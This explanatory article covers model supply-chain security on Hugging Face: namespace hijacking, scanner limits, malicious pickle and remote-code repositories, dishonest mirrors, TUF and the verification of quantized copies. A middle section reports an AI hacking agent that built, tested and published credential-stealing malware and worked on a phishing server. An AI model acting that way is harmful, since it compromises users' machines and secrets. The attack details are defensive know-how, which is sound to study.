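A user who types the correct name can also get a stranger's model. When someone deletes their Hugging Face account, the account name becomes available again, and whoever registers it can publish models under the old names. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated this in 2025 and named it "Model Namespace Reuse".

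The effect on existing programs depends on whether the old owner moved the models elsewhere. After a company takeover, for example, the buyer may transfer the models to its own account and delete the old account. The Hub then redirects requests for the old names, so nobody has to change their code.

| | Owner deleted the account with its models | Owner transferred the models, then deleted the account |
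| --- | --- | --- |
| Programs that use the old name | Fail with a "not found" error (HTTP 404) | Keep working through a redirect (HTTP 307) |
| After an attacker registers the name | Start working again, with the attacker's model | Switch to the attacker's model without interruption |

The transfer case is worse because the redirect keeps working until an attacker's repository takes precedence over it, so developers see no failure that would give them a reason to look into the name.

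Unit 42 showed that the problem extended to cloud companies' catalogs of ready-to-use models. Google's Vertex AI lets customers deploy models from Hugging Face and puts a green check mark beside those that Google has verified will deploy. The researchers found several check-marked models whose author accounts no longer existed on Hugging Face. They registered one of the account names and uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone run commands remotely. When Vertex AI deployed the model under its old name, they gained access to the dedicated container running it, which had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud.

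The same attack worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where the researchers obtained the permissions of the customer's deployed endpoint, which gave them initial access to that customer's cloud account. They also found reusable names in Kaggle's catalog and in thousands of open-source repositories, some very popular. Customers of these catalogs could have received a hijacked model without visiting Hugging Face. The check mark would not have warned them, because it indicated whether a model could run on Google's service, and the attacker's model could.

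Unit 42 removed the backdoors from its test models and doesn't report any criminal use of the technique. After it informed Google in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose authors had disappeared and blocking their deployment. This closes most of the gap on Vertex AI, but someone else can still take over a name between two scans. If the scan looks only for missing authors, it also won't detect a name that someone else has already taken over. Unit 42 wrote that the core problem remained for anyone who requests models by name alone.

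Pinning works well against this attack because the new owner of a name can't give a malicious model the old commit identifier. A program that requests the old commit either fails or gets the original files. Unit 42 recommends pinning for this reason and advises companies to search their code for model names that strangers could register. Such names turn up in unexpected places, such as default settings, comments and example notebooks.

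### What the hub scans

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository, and each new commit triggers a scan. Several scanners are involved:

| Scanner | What it examines | What it can find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program | Every file | Known malware |
| Hugging Face's pickle import scan | Pickle files | Functions that the file imports |
| Guardian, from the company Protect AI | Model files | Exploits in pickle, Keras and other formats |
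| JFrog's scanner | Model files | Embedded code that appears malicious |

Cisco announced that it would provide a version of ClamAV adapted to AI models to scan every public file. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner: Protect AI*, Guardian also draws on vulnerability reports from bug bounty hunters.

The pickle scan reads a file's instructions, including its imports, without running them. An ordinary PyTorch model imports a few functions for rebuilding blocks of numbers. The altered pickle in Hugging Face's demonstration imports `exec`, which runs any text as Python code. The website lists each file's imports beside it and highlights the suspicious ones.

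The scanner then needs a rule for which imports are suspicious. It can flag functions on a list of dangerous ones, but it will miss any that nobody has thought to add. Or it can flag every function that isn't on a list of permitted ones. This is much harder to get around, but it also blocks harmless models that use an uncommon library. Hugging Face maintains lists of safe and unsafe imports on what it calls a best-effort basis, and warns that the scan is "not 100% foolproof".

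Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a tool that runs on the user's own machine and checks a pickle file's imports against a list of permitted ones. Fickling does this when a program loads the file, so it can stop the load, whereas the Hub's scan only labels the file.

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, each scanned file gets a badge marking it as fine or infected, and the repository shows a warning if any file is unsafe. If a file has no badge, its scan may be pending or may have failed. Hugging Face says scanning can take a few minutes, and people can download the file in the meantime.

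The warning alone doesn't block a download. The file description that the Python library requests doesn't include a scan result, so someone who downloads from the command line may never learn of the website's warning. Downloads stop only when Hugging Face disables or removes the repository, or when the user's software blocks the file.

Hugging Face advises owners to delete a suspicious file, after which the repository "will appear back as safe". But the file remains in older commits, so anyone who pinned one of them can still download it, even though the repository no longer carries the warning.

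### How often scanners are right

On March 30, 2026, a researcher found a 10.2 KB pickle file on Hugging Face that was disguised as a Qwen2 language model and opened a reverse shell. The file had been there for three days and had 108 downloads. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), every scanner either had returned "No issue" or was still waiting to examine it. Scans evidently don't always finish within the few minutes given in Hugging Face's documentation.

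Malicious pickles were an old problem by then. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* had described models that ran code when a user loaded them, and heise online's *Hugging Face: Malicious ML models uncovered on development platform* covered a later group that the company ReversingLabs named "nullifAI". One general weakness of scanning is that a scanner and a loading program may interpret an unusual file differently, so the scanner can miss code that the loading program runs.

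*PickleBall*, the 2025 paper on pickle files, tested a stricter approach. Its method analyzes the source code of the library that produced a model to identify the functions a harmless model from that library needs, then blocks everything else when the model is loaded. The method rejected all the malicious models in the paper's test set but correctly loaded only 79.8% of the harmless ones. The existing scanners the paper tested missed some known malicious models.

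Blocking one harmless model in five might be tolerable for a bank, but a public hub couldn't do it. Even a much lower rate of false alarms causes trouble at this scale. Hugging Face had 3,273,389 public model repositories in November 2026, according to Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, whose scan of them found five malicious models. Suppose, generously, that 1,000 repositories are malicious, and that a scanner catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The share of its warnings that are correct is then

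$$\frac{950}{950 + 32{,}724} \approx 2.8\%$$

JFrog designed its scanner to reduce false alarms because users who see 35 warnings for every real case soon learn to ignore them, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner: JFrog*. Code inside a weights file is often harmless, so the scanner analyzes what the code would do before reporting a threat. But a scanner that accepts more unfamiliar code is also more likely to miss malicious code that looks ordinary.

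### Code beside the weights

The safetensors format keeps code out of the weights file but doesn't restrict the other files in the repository. When a model needs its own Python code, the `auto_map` entry in `config.json` names the file. If the user has set `trust_remote_code`, the transformers library reads this entry, then downloads and imports the Python file, which runs the code before the library reads any weights. An attacker can therefore put malware beside a harmless safetensors file, or leave out the weights.

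Python files are also harder to scan than pickles. A pickle that holds only weights should import very little, so an unexpected function stands out. Ordinary programs often start other programs, read settings and download files, but so does malware, and a scanner can't easily infer the purpose.

Most users lose little by refusing such code, since Siddiq and colleagues found it in fewer than 2% of Hugging Face repositories. People who try new architectures soon after release most need the option to run it.

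### Fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency

In autumn 2026, the company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories that seven Hugging Face accounts had published. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) summarizes the company's report. The repositories posed as small test versions of Qwen2, and the attacker was targeting people who run models on servers with graphics processors, with the programs Xinference and GPUStack. People often load a tiny model just to test a server, and probably don't examine it as closely as one they intend to use.

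The attack required no software flaw. If the victim had allowed `trust_remote_code`, the Python file installed a cryptocurrency miner on the victim's machine. The most popular repository, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, contained no model. Its script disguised the miner as a Linux system process, restarted it whenever it stopped, and removed competing miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell, so the attacker could still have access after the victim deleted the miner.

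Pluto discovered the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope deleted the related accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared a few days later. A later version included a script that could break out of a container and take over the host server.

By October 28, `qwen2-tiny` had 28,412 downloads, and Hugging Face's automatic checks had not flagged it. The Protect AI and JFrog scanners searched for known malware and dangerous file formats, and did not recognize what the Python code did.

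The campaign had tens of thousands of downloads, but Pluto cautions that the number of victims was probably far smaller. In one case, nine machines that seemed to belong to the same cluster began mining together and stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened. Pluto estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, or roughly 18 cents per download of the leading repository. That is a poor return, although the reverse shells could have been worth more to the attacker than the mining.

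### An AI agent that published malware

On November 24, 2026, a new account uploaded a fake model called `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`. JFrog's researchers concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested it, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The agent was ARTEX, a hacking system running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog could not identify the person directing it.

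The fake model contained code in three places, each of which would run under different conditions:

| Location of the code | When it could run | What prevents it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Python files named in `config.json` | The user loads the model with `trust_remote_code` | Leaving the option off |
| Two pickle files | The user loads them without restrictions | The default settings of PyTorch 2.6 and later |
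| The chat template | A program formats a conversation | The restricted environment in which transformers runs templates |

Some servers run templates without that restricted environment, so the third route could still work. The code collected environment variables, where companies often keep passwords and tokens, along with credentials for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many servers. It then uploaded everything to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, using a write token included in the code. A company that lets its model servers connect to Hugging Face might not notice such an upload. ThreatRoundup recommends letting those servers download from the Hub but blocking uploads.

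The code first ran 14 seconds after the upload, when the agent tested it on its own machine. The test worked, sending the agent's API key, database password and task list to the repository. JFrog could therefore see what the agent was working on, which included a phishing server.

The account then uploaded nine malformed repositories to test how a library loads tokenizers. Five hours after the first model, it published another, `mistral-7b-utterance`, which seemed to target a particular model-serving platform. This model had no weights or pickle files, so pickle scanning had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no data from real victims.

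The fake Mistral model, `qwen2-tiny` and the pickle from March all lacked real weights. A genuine model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, so a hub could flag a repository that claims to hold one but contains only a few kilobytes. This check would raise false alarms on legitimate repositories that hold only a tokenizer or settings, and attackers could evade it by copying in the weights of a real model. Still, it would take little computation and would have drawn attention to all three.

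### When the safeguard fails

Users who leave `trust_remote_code` off still rely on the library to enforce the setting. In June 2026, Pluto Security disclosed CVE-2026-4372, a flaw in transformers that let a model's configuration file run code even with the option off. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model load* (2026) explains that an attacker only had to craft the file and wait for someone to load the model with `from_pretrained`. The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (2026). Underhill's *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (2026) reports that the code could reach cloud credentials, SSH keys and API tokens on the victim's machine. An attacker who found a publisher's token among them could upload malware under that publisher's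 name.

Three more flaws followed the next month in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models. They too bypassed the safeguard against custom code and let a malicious repository run commands on any machine that loaded it (Mascellino, 2026, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*).

Safetensors could not have prevented the flaw in transformers, because the danger came from a configuration file, which users tend to regard as harmless data. Pinning a model doesn't protect against this kind of flaw either, unless someone has examined the pinned files. Users need to update the library, and those who load models from strangers have good reason to use a container without credentials or network access.

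### What scanning is good for

Scanning is still useful. Hardly any users could examine the files of even one large model, and Hugging Face scans millions of repositories for free. Once a researcher reports malware, a scanner can find exact copies anywhere on the hub and often recognize slightly altered ones. Companies can also check models they have already downloaded for the ARTEX code, using two detection rules that JFrog published. This detection forces attackers to keep writing new malware, although the ARTEX case suggests that AI agents are making this easier.

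The benefit depends on how quickly the hub uses what researchers find. When Antipov wrote about the mining campaign, Hugging Face had blocked `qwen2-tiny`, but a copy under another account was still available. The hub could find exact copies by searching for the blocked file's digest.

Companies can also enforce the scan results. Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* shows a rule for a proxy, a server through which all of a company's downloads pass. The rule rejects any Hugging Face model whose scan is incomplete or whose result is anything other than "SAFE". Users of the website should also wait if a scan result is missing. The rule would probably have admitted `mistral-7b-utterance`, since that model drew no warning. To block it, the company would also have to reject repositories with Python files until somebody had read the code and pinned the commit.

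## Mirrors, caches and offline copies

China bans Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, so many developers there get its models from copies on other servers. Companies elsewhere keep copies to save bandwidth, and some organizations carry them on disks to machines without internet access. Each copy should have the same bytes as the original. Users can check this by comparing SHA-256 digests, provided they get the reference digest from somewhere other than the copy.

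### Who keeps copies

HF-Mirror is a public mirror that presents Hugging Face's repositories at hf-mirror.com. It describes itself as a public-interest project for AI developers in China and asks for donations. Sufy's *Huggingface 镜像站* offers the same service and describes it in nearly the same words. Users of these sites keep the usual repository names and change only the server.

A model may also be on a second hub. Xinference downloads from ModelScope if the computer's language is Simplified Chinese, according to Xinference's *Download Sources*. A ModelScope repository has its own Git history, so its commit identifiers differ from those on Hugging Face even when every file is identical. A commit identifier recorded on one hub therefore can't be used to pin the model on the other, but identical weight files have the same SHA-256 digests on both.

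Many companies route downloads through a caching proxy, a server that fetches a file from the hub once and then gives its copy to everyone who requests it. Employees can still load cached models when the hub is down. Pulp's *Using with Hugging Face CLI* describes one such proxy.

Volunteers also keep copies on Hugging Face itself. An organization called *backups* has a copy of the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-0528. On its page, the organization asks Hugging Face not to delete it and argues that the copies shouldn't take up additional space because they use Xet. Users can compare the pointers of two such repositories without downloading the weights.

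*Comic text model mirror* lists the source repository, commit and SHA-256 of copied files. The collection covers models from individual accounts, which its maintainer considers more likely to disappear than those from institutions. Anyone can check the list against the originals while they still exist.

### What changes when the user sets another endpoint

The Python library sends its requests to the address in the `HF_ENDPOINT` setting, which is huggingface.co by default. Hugging Face's *Environment variables* suggests changing it for organizations with a private hub. People use the same setting to reach public mirrors and company proxies.

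When the library is set to use a mirror's endpoint, the mirror supplies the metadata that the library requests before downloading a file, including the commit identifier and the SHA-256 digest. A dishonest operator can therefore alter some of the weights and report a matching digest, and the library caches the altered file under that digest.

Pinning doesn't help here, because the download function doesn't check that the commit reported by the server is the one the user requested. If the two differ, the library treats the requested revision as a branch or tag and stores the reported commit as its current version. If the server reports no commit, the download stops with a message that the file doesn't seem to be on huggingface.co. This check catches a badly configured proxy, but a dishonest mirror can pass it by sending a commit identifier.

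`hf cache verify` has the same problem, because the mirror supplies the checksums if `HF_ENDPOINT` still points to it. The user has to change the setting back to huggingface.co before running the command.

The endpoint's operator may also receive the user's access token. When a program uses a token, for example to download a model whose publisher restricts access, the library includes it in its requests. A token used with a mirror should therefore have read permission only.

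Users can easily forget the setting, because HF-Mirror recommends adding it to the file that configures every new terminal session, after which all programs started from a terminal use the mirror. Some software switches to a mirror automatically. According to its *Weights* documentation, the chemistry library Uni-Mol tries Hugging Face first, then retries with hf-mirror.com if that fails and the user hasn't chosen an endpoint. Someone who can block a user's connection to Hugging Face can therefore redirect the download to a mirror the user may never have heard of.

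Pulp's example for company proxies uses an `http://` address, so TLS doesn't protect the connection. Anyone who can intercept traffic inside the company could replace both the file and its digest.

There seems to be no public report of a Hugging Face mirror serving altered weights. But the default tools would not detect the alteration, so the lack of reports isn't very strong evidence that it hasn't happened.

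### Attacks with authentic files

A mirror can also do harm without altering anything. Cappos, Samuel and colleagues (2008), in *A Look In the Mirror*, studied ten package managers, the programs that install and update software on Linux and similar systems. Most Linux distributions rely on mirrors run by outsiders, and many sign their software so that a mirror can't change it. The paper considered an attacker who controls a mirror and has no signing key, but has kept old packages with known security flaws. Three of the attacks matter most for models:

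- In a replay attack, the mirror serves an old, correctly signed package as if it were current, and the attacker then exploits the flaw in it. Most package managers refuse to downgrade installed software, so this works only for new installations.
- In a freeze attack, the mirror keeps presenting the versions that the user has already seen, so the user never learns about an update that fixes a flaw.
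- In a mismatched-version attack, the mirror combines packages from different dates. The attacker can choose a vulnerable version of each, even if the distribution never offered those versions together.

All ten package managers were vulnerable to freeze attacks. Protection against the other two attacks depended on what the distribution signed. An attacker could mix versions freely if the distribution signed each package separately, but had to reproduce the whole collection as it stood on a single past date if the distribution signed one list covering all the packages.

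Getting control of a mirror was easy. The researchers invented a company, Lockdown Hosting, and an administrator for it, then rented a server for $200 a month. All five distributions they approached (Ubuntu, Debian, Fedora, CentOS and openSUSE) accepted it as an official mirror. The computers that connected to it included military and government machines.

The researchers served only correct, current files and used 13 days of requests to their CentOS mirror to estimate what an attacker could have done. With 25 exploitable old package versions, an attacker could have compromised about 900 computers by mixing versions from different dates, or fewer than 500 if limited to versions from a single date. If the package manager had used a signed list and protected against replay and freezing, the number would have been zero. These estimates are rough. The researchers couldn't tell updates from new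 installations in the logs, which inflates the numbers, but they also picked the vulnerable versions at random, whereas an attacker would look for flaws in popular packages.

All three attacks would work on someone who downloads `main` from a model mirror. The mirror can report an old commit as the newest one, or keep reporting the same commit after the publisher has corrected the chat template. It can also combine last month's tokenizer with this month's weights, because the library requests each file separately. The harm is usually smaller than with an operating system because old weights don't give an attacker access to the computer, although old Python code might. A proxy can cause the same problem by accident if it caches the commit that `main` points to for too long.

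### How The Update Framework prevents them

Cappos and Samuel later helped to design The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for distributing updates through servers that users don't have to trust. It relies on signed metadata, which a mirror can copy but not alter. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* describes four required files, each signed by a separate role with its own keys:

| File | Contents | What it prevents |
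| --- | --- | --- |
| `root.json` | The keys for each role, and how many of them must sign | Misuse of a single stolen key, if the role requires several |
| `targets.json` | The digests and sizes of the files that users download | Altered files |
| `snapshot.json` | The versions of all the `targets` files | Mismatched versions |
| `timestamp.json` | The digest and size of the current `snapshot.json` | Freeze attacks |

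All four TUF metadata files have expiration dates, and `timestamp.json` expires especially soon. A user's software fetches this file first. A mirror that is hiding a recent update can offer only an old `timestamp.json`, which the software rejects once it expires. The software also records the versions it has seen and refuses older ones, which prevents replay, or what TUF calls a rollback attack. A new user's software has no such record, so a replay can succeed until the old metadata expires.

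The publisher has to sign `timestamp.json` often, so the signing key normally stays on a server connected to the internet, where it is easiest to steal. TUF limits the damage by using different keys for the other files. Someone who steals only the timestamp key can hide updates until `snapshot.json` expires but can't add or replace a file.

The Update Framework (TUF) can't force a hostile mirror to deliver an update. If the mirror withholds one, the user's software should at least recognize that it may be missing an update, according to TUF's *Security*.

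No model hub appears to use TUF for the models it hosts, but Sigstore distributes its own root keys in a TUF repository. *Update Timestamp (#1232)*, a change to that repository, includes tests with TUF software. TUF therefore helps people get the right keys to verify a model's Sigstore signature, but this doesn't show that the model is the latest version.

A post on Sigstore's blog, *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, calls the constant re-signing "by far the most controversial part of TUF" because it addresses a narrow threat. The threat is even narrower for weights, because few people rely on new weights to fix security holes. Size would also be a problem for a large hub with many publishers, because `snapshot.json` grows with the number of parties allowed to sign for their own files. The case for TUF is stronger for repositories that contain code.

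### Kalu and Davis on what a registry can't pass on

*Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) considers whether publishers still need to sign their files if registries become very secure. The paper uses "registry" to mean a central service such as Hugging Face or PyPI, the main index of Python packages. A registry can require two-factor authentication from publishers, keep records of uploads and encrypt its connections. These controls protect someone who downloads from the registry, but someone who gets the file from a mirror a year later can't use them to check it. A signature can accompany the file, so Kalu and Davis conclude that publishers should still sign.

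They classify distribution by the number of parties involved:

| Route | Parties | Single point of control or failure? | Need for signing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directly from producer to user | 2 | No | None to optional |
| Through a central registry | 3 | Yes | Optional to important |
| Through a registry and then a mirror, delivery network or proxy | 4 | No | Important |

The classification assumes that parties who exchange files directly have a secure connection, and that a producer and user who deal without an intermediary already trust each other. It also assumes that nobody can intercept uploads to the registry or downloads from it. But mirrors, caches and offline environments may be insecure, so users of mirrors need a way to check files that doesn't depend on the mirror.

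Kalu and Davis acknowledge that real registries can be less secure than the assumptions imply. They cite RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby programming language, which attackers broke into in 2013 and which had a bug in 2016 that could have let people replace some uploaded files. The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 supports their point.

The number of parties is only a crude measure of risk, though. An ordinary download from Hugging Face already involves four parties, because the hub delivers large files through a commercial delivery network. A company's own proxy counts the same as a stranger's mirror. The table lists no single point of failure for mirrors, but a user who sets `HF_ENDPOINT` to one mirror depends entirely on that server.

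A more serious objection to relying on signatures alone is that they don't show whether a version is outdated. To detect that, users also need something like TUF's expiration dates. In their 2008 study, Cappos and colleagues found that the package manager YUM relied on package signatures and was still open to replay and freeze attacks. Kalu and Davis cite this study when they call signing "the primary defense against mirror and path attacks".

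Digests, like signatures, can be used to check a file outside the registry. Kalu and Davis's broad definition of "signing" includes a digest that a publisher releases through its own authenticated channel, such as its website. A digest from the hub doesn't meet that definition, because the hub controls it, but a user can record it and use it to check a copy from any source. The user then has to trust the hub's record but not the mirror. Kalu and Davis's argument is strongest when nobody recorded a digest and the hub can't be reached.

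### Checking a 14 GB model from a mirror

Suppose a developer downloads a 14 GB model from a mirror, with the weights divided into three files. The developer's team has tested a particular commit on Hugging Face and wants the same version. The check has four steps:

1. Take the 40-character commit identifier from the team's records or from Hugging Face, not from the mirror.
2. Clone the Git repository from Hugging Face without the large files, and check out that commit. Git doesn't use `HF_ENDPOINT`, so it connects to the address in the command.
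3. Compute the SHA-256 of the three weight files from the mirror, and compare the results with the pointers in the clone.
4. Replace the pointers in the clone with the weight files, and discard everything else that came from the mirror.

The last step ensures that the configuration, chat template and any Python code also come from the pinned commit. Without it, the developer could verify all 14 GB of weights and then run a malicious script from the mirror.

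If the three digests match, the files are the ones Hugging Face recorded for that commit, even if the mirror is untrustworthy. The match doesn't rule out a stolen token, an outdated commit or an unsafe model.

A developer who can't reach Hugging Face can still check a 14 GB download this way if they get the 40-character commit identifier from a source they trust, such as a colleague abroad who reads it out over the phone. If the mirror also offers the Git repository, the developer can clone it from there even without trusting the operator, who can't change the pointers without changing the commit identifier. But if the developer copies the identifier from the mirror's own page, a match proves only that the mirror's files are consistent with one another.

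Checking a copy of a model is harder once the original repository has disappeared. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 2 repositories began returning a "not found" error, which looks the same whether the owner has deleted a repository or made it private. Users of Hugging Face's forum found what appeared to be unofficial copies, but the hub no longer supplied the original files' digests to compare them against.

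Someone who saved the commit identifier can still verify a copy that includes the Git history, and someone who saved the digests can verify the weights without that history. Anyone who downloaded the original from the hub also has the digests, as file names in their cache. If none of these are available, a publisher's signature would also work, if one exists. Agreement between two mirrors is weaker evidence, because both may have copied the same altered file. It makes sense to save a clone without the weights for every model in use, since it contains both the commit identifier and the digests.

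### Machines without internet access

Military and other sensitive organizations often keep computers disconnected from the internet. An employee downloads the model on a connected machine, copies it to a disk and carries the disk to the offline machine. `hf cache verify` has to contact the hub, so it works only on the connected machine and can't detect anything that happens to the disk afterwards.

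The employee can protect the transfer to the offline machine by listing the SHA-256 digest of every file, saving the list on the disk and writing the digest of the list itself on paper. That means copying only 64 characters by hand, however many files there are. On the offline machine, a colleague computes the digest of the list, compares it with the paper, and then checks the files against the list. These checks detect damage to the disk and tampering by someone who had the disk but couldn't change the paper. They don't detect changes the connected machine made to the model before the employee made the list.

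A disconnected machine receives no notice of new versions, so its owner has in effect chosen to freeze it. TUF would be awkward to use here because someone would have to carry fresh metadata to the machine each time the old metadata expired.

### Withdrawn models and unlabeled files

Deleting a model from the hub doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded. In 2024, Microsoft released the language model WizardLM 2 and withdrew it a few hours later because the model had not undergone a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already uploaded the model again to GitHub and Hugging Face. Anyone with the original digests could have used them to confirm that such a copy was authentic, but not to learn why Microsoft had withdrawn the model.

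A company's proxy can keep serving a malicious model after Hugging Face has removed it, unless an administrator also deletes it from the proxy. A hub can block new uploads of a withdrawn file by its digest, but changing a single byte of the file changes the digest and gets around the block.

After Civitai, a website for image-generation models, banned models of real people, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, many under names such as "Test model". 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that visitors to a separate website can locate the copies by entering a model's name, old link or SHA-256. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* later reported that people could still find the models through the archive.

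That website lets users look up a file's origin by its digest, but it covers only one collection. Hugging Face doesn't seem to offer such a lookup for the whole hub. A user in the forum thread *Model File Lookup by SHA256 Hash* says that no public service does this and suggests a script that indexes the files on one's own disk. The script can find duplicates, but it can't identify where a file came from.

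Someone who receives an unlabeled weight file has to guess its source. If it is a safetensors file, its header lists the names and shapes of the blocks of numbers, which usually reveal the architecture. The recipient can then compare the file's digest with those recorded in the pointers of likely repositories, including their older commits. A match identifies the file, but a mismatch could mean that someone tampered with the weights or that an honest volunteer saved the same model in another format, which changes the digest.

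## Converted and quantized copies

Many people who run an open model use a smaller copy made by someone other than its developer, usually a volunteer, who has converted the weights to another format and rounded them. Users can't check this copy against the developer's digests, so they need another way to find out whether that person changed anything else.

### Why people use these copies

The developer's files often need more memory than most laptops can spare. IBM's Granite, for example, stores each weight in 16 bits and takes up 17.6 GB. Quantization shrinks the files by storing the weights with fewer bits. At about 4.5 bits per weight, a common choice, Granite takes up roughly 5 GB and loses a little accuracy. Most quantized copies are GGUF files, which programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama can run.

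Developers typically release full-precision weights and leave quantization to the community, as Fogel and colleagues point out in their work on chat templates. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories. Some developers publish their own GGUF versions, which KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) advises users to choose when available.

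Conversion usually takes two steps. A script packs the developer's weights, settings, tokenizer and chat template into a full-precision GGUF file, and then a program from the llama.cpp project rounds the weights. The packing changes the digest even if every weight keeps its exact value.

### What rounding does to the digest

Suppose a model contains the four weights 0.13, −0.52, 0.31 and 0.70. The quantizer picks a scale *s* and stores each weight *w* as a whole number, which here has to lie between −8 and 7 to fit into 4 bits:

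$$\text{code} = \text{round}(w / s), \qquad \text{restored weight} = s \times \text{code}$$

With a scale of 0.1, the result is:

| Original weight | Weight divided by 0.1 | Stored code | Restored weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.13 | 1.3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| −0.52 | −5.2 | −5 | −0.5 |
| 0.31 | 3.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.7 |

The four original weights take up 8 bytes. The four codes take up 2, plus the scale, which a real file typically shares among 16 or 32 weights. The quantized file has a different SHA-256 digest, so users can't verify it with the developer's digest or signature. They can't undo the rounding to check the original digest either, because a weight of 0.09 would also have become 1.

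Users of the copy therefore have to trust the converter, who could have altered the weights or the template, or made a mistake. The converter's own signature doesn't rule out tampering or mistakes. Liu and Tsai cite a study of 327 GGUF files that found defective builds even among official ones.

### Repeating the conversion

The surest solution is for users to download the original, check it against the developer's digests or signature, and quantize it themselves on an ordinary processor. They then have to trust the developer and llama.cpp, but not a volunteer. Few people are likely to bother, since this requires the large download they were trying to avoid.

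Alternatively, one person could check a published copy for everyone by repeating the conversion and comparing the SHA-256 digests. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories and found none that published enough information to do this. The source weights and calibration data were available for 148 of them, but no repository fully described the software build used for the rounding.

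No file could have passed on its metadata alone, because GGUF has no standard field for the build. A checker can still try likely settings until the digests match, and Liu and Tsai estimate that at least three of the 198 files are reproducible this way. But if no guess works, the checker can't tell an unusual build from tampering.

They then tried to reproduce eight files from a publisher that documents its conversions better than most. The files were a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of each of four Qwen models. Using only the information on the model pages, they matched the weights of one file. After they supplied the missing settings, they matched seven on an x86 processor and five on an ARM processor.

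One missing setting was the precision of each block of weights. The publisher had labeled the 4-bit files "Q4_K_M", the name of a standard preset, but stored some blocks in the newer models at higher precision than the preset specifies.

Another cause was the way the software does arithmetic. A real quantizer searches for the scale that gives the smallest total error. (In the example above, 0.102 is slightly better than 0.1.) Some builds multiply and add in a single step and round once, while others round after each operation. If two scales are almost equally good, this difference in rounding can change which one the quantizer picks, and with it the stored codes. Turning off the combined step with a compiler option made the 4-bit files from the newer software identical on both processors, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model tested. A proposal to make this the default in llama.cpp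 was still open in September 2026.

Many converters also use an importance matrix, a set of statistics collected by running the model on sample text. The quantizer uses it to identify where errors matter most. Liu and Tsai recomputed a matrix from the same text and got values that typically differed by about 0.005%, which was enough to change 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the finished file. Converters therefore need to publish the matrix itself, not just name the text.

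Only an exact match with the checker's own copy rules out small malicious edits. Two untampered builds of one 4-bit model differed in 0.22% of the weights, so an attacker could hide edits among differences that occur anyway. Liu and Tsai altered the weights for a single word in steps so small that all three of their statistical checks missed them. The altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

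### A signed record of the conversion

A converter could publish a signed statement listing the digests of the source weights, the importance matrix and the finished file, along with the precision settings and the exact software build. Anyone with enough bandwidth could then repeat the conversion and post the result in a transparency log, where other users could look up the digest of their own copy.

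If nobody repeats the conversion, users must trust the converter's statement, although the signature makes it hard for the converter to deny later having made a false one. Liu and Tsai found that none of the specifications they examined requires all the necessary details. For example, a draft submitted to the IETF records the digests of the source, the tool and the output, but doesn't require the importance matrix or a description of the build.

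### Testing whether one model derives from another

Statistical tests can be run without the converter's cooperation. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that compares samples of two models' weights. For a model with seven billion parameters, it reads 100–300 MB instead of the full 15 GB. It chooses sample positions based on each block's role, layer and size, so it reads the same positions in any two models of the same shape. If a file is quantized, the tool first restores approximate weights.

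One of its measures is the cosine similarity between the two lists of sampled weights, *x* and *y*:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

Identical lists score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. The four weights in the example above score 0.999 against their rounded versions. A real 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool combines this score with three other measures, such as how the spread of the weights varies from layer to layer, to estimate the probability that one model derives from the other.

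Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on 13 models with documented parents. It ranked the right parent first every time and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between models from different families. This is a good result, but the sample is small. Even if the comparisons were independent, zero errors in 107 would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 3%. The figures also exclude the benchmark's one quantized copy, so they cover only models at ordinary precision.

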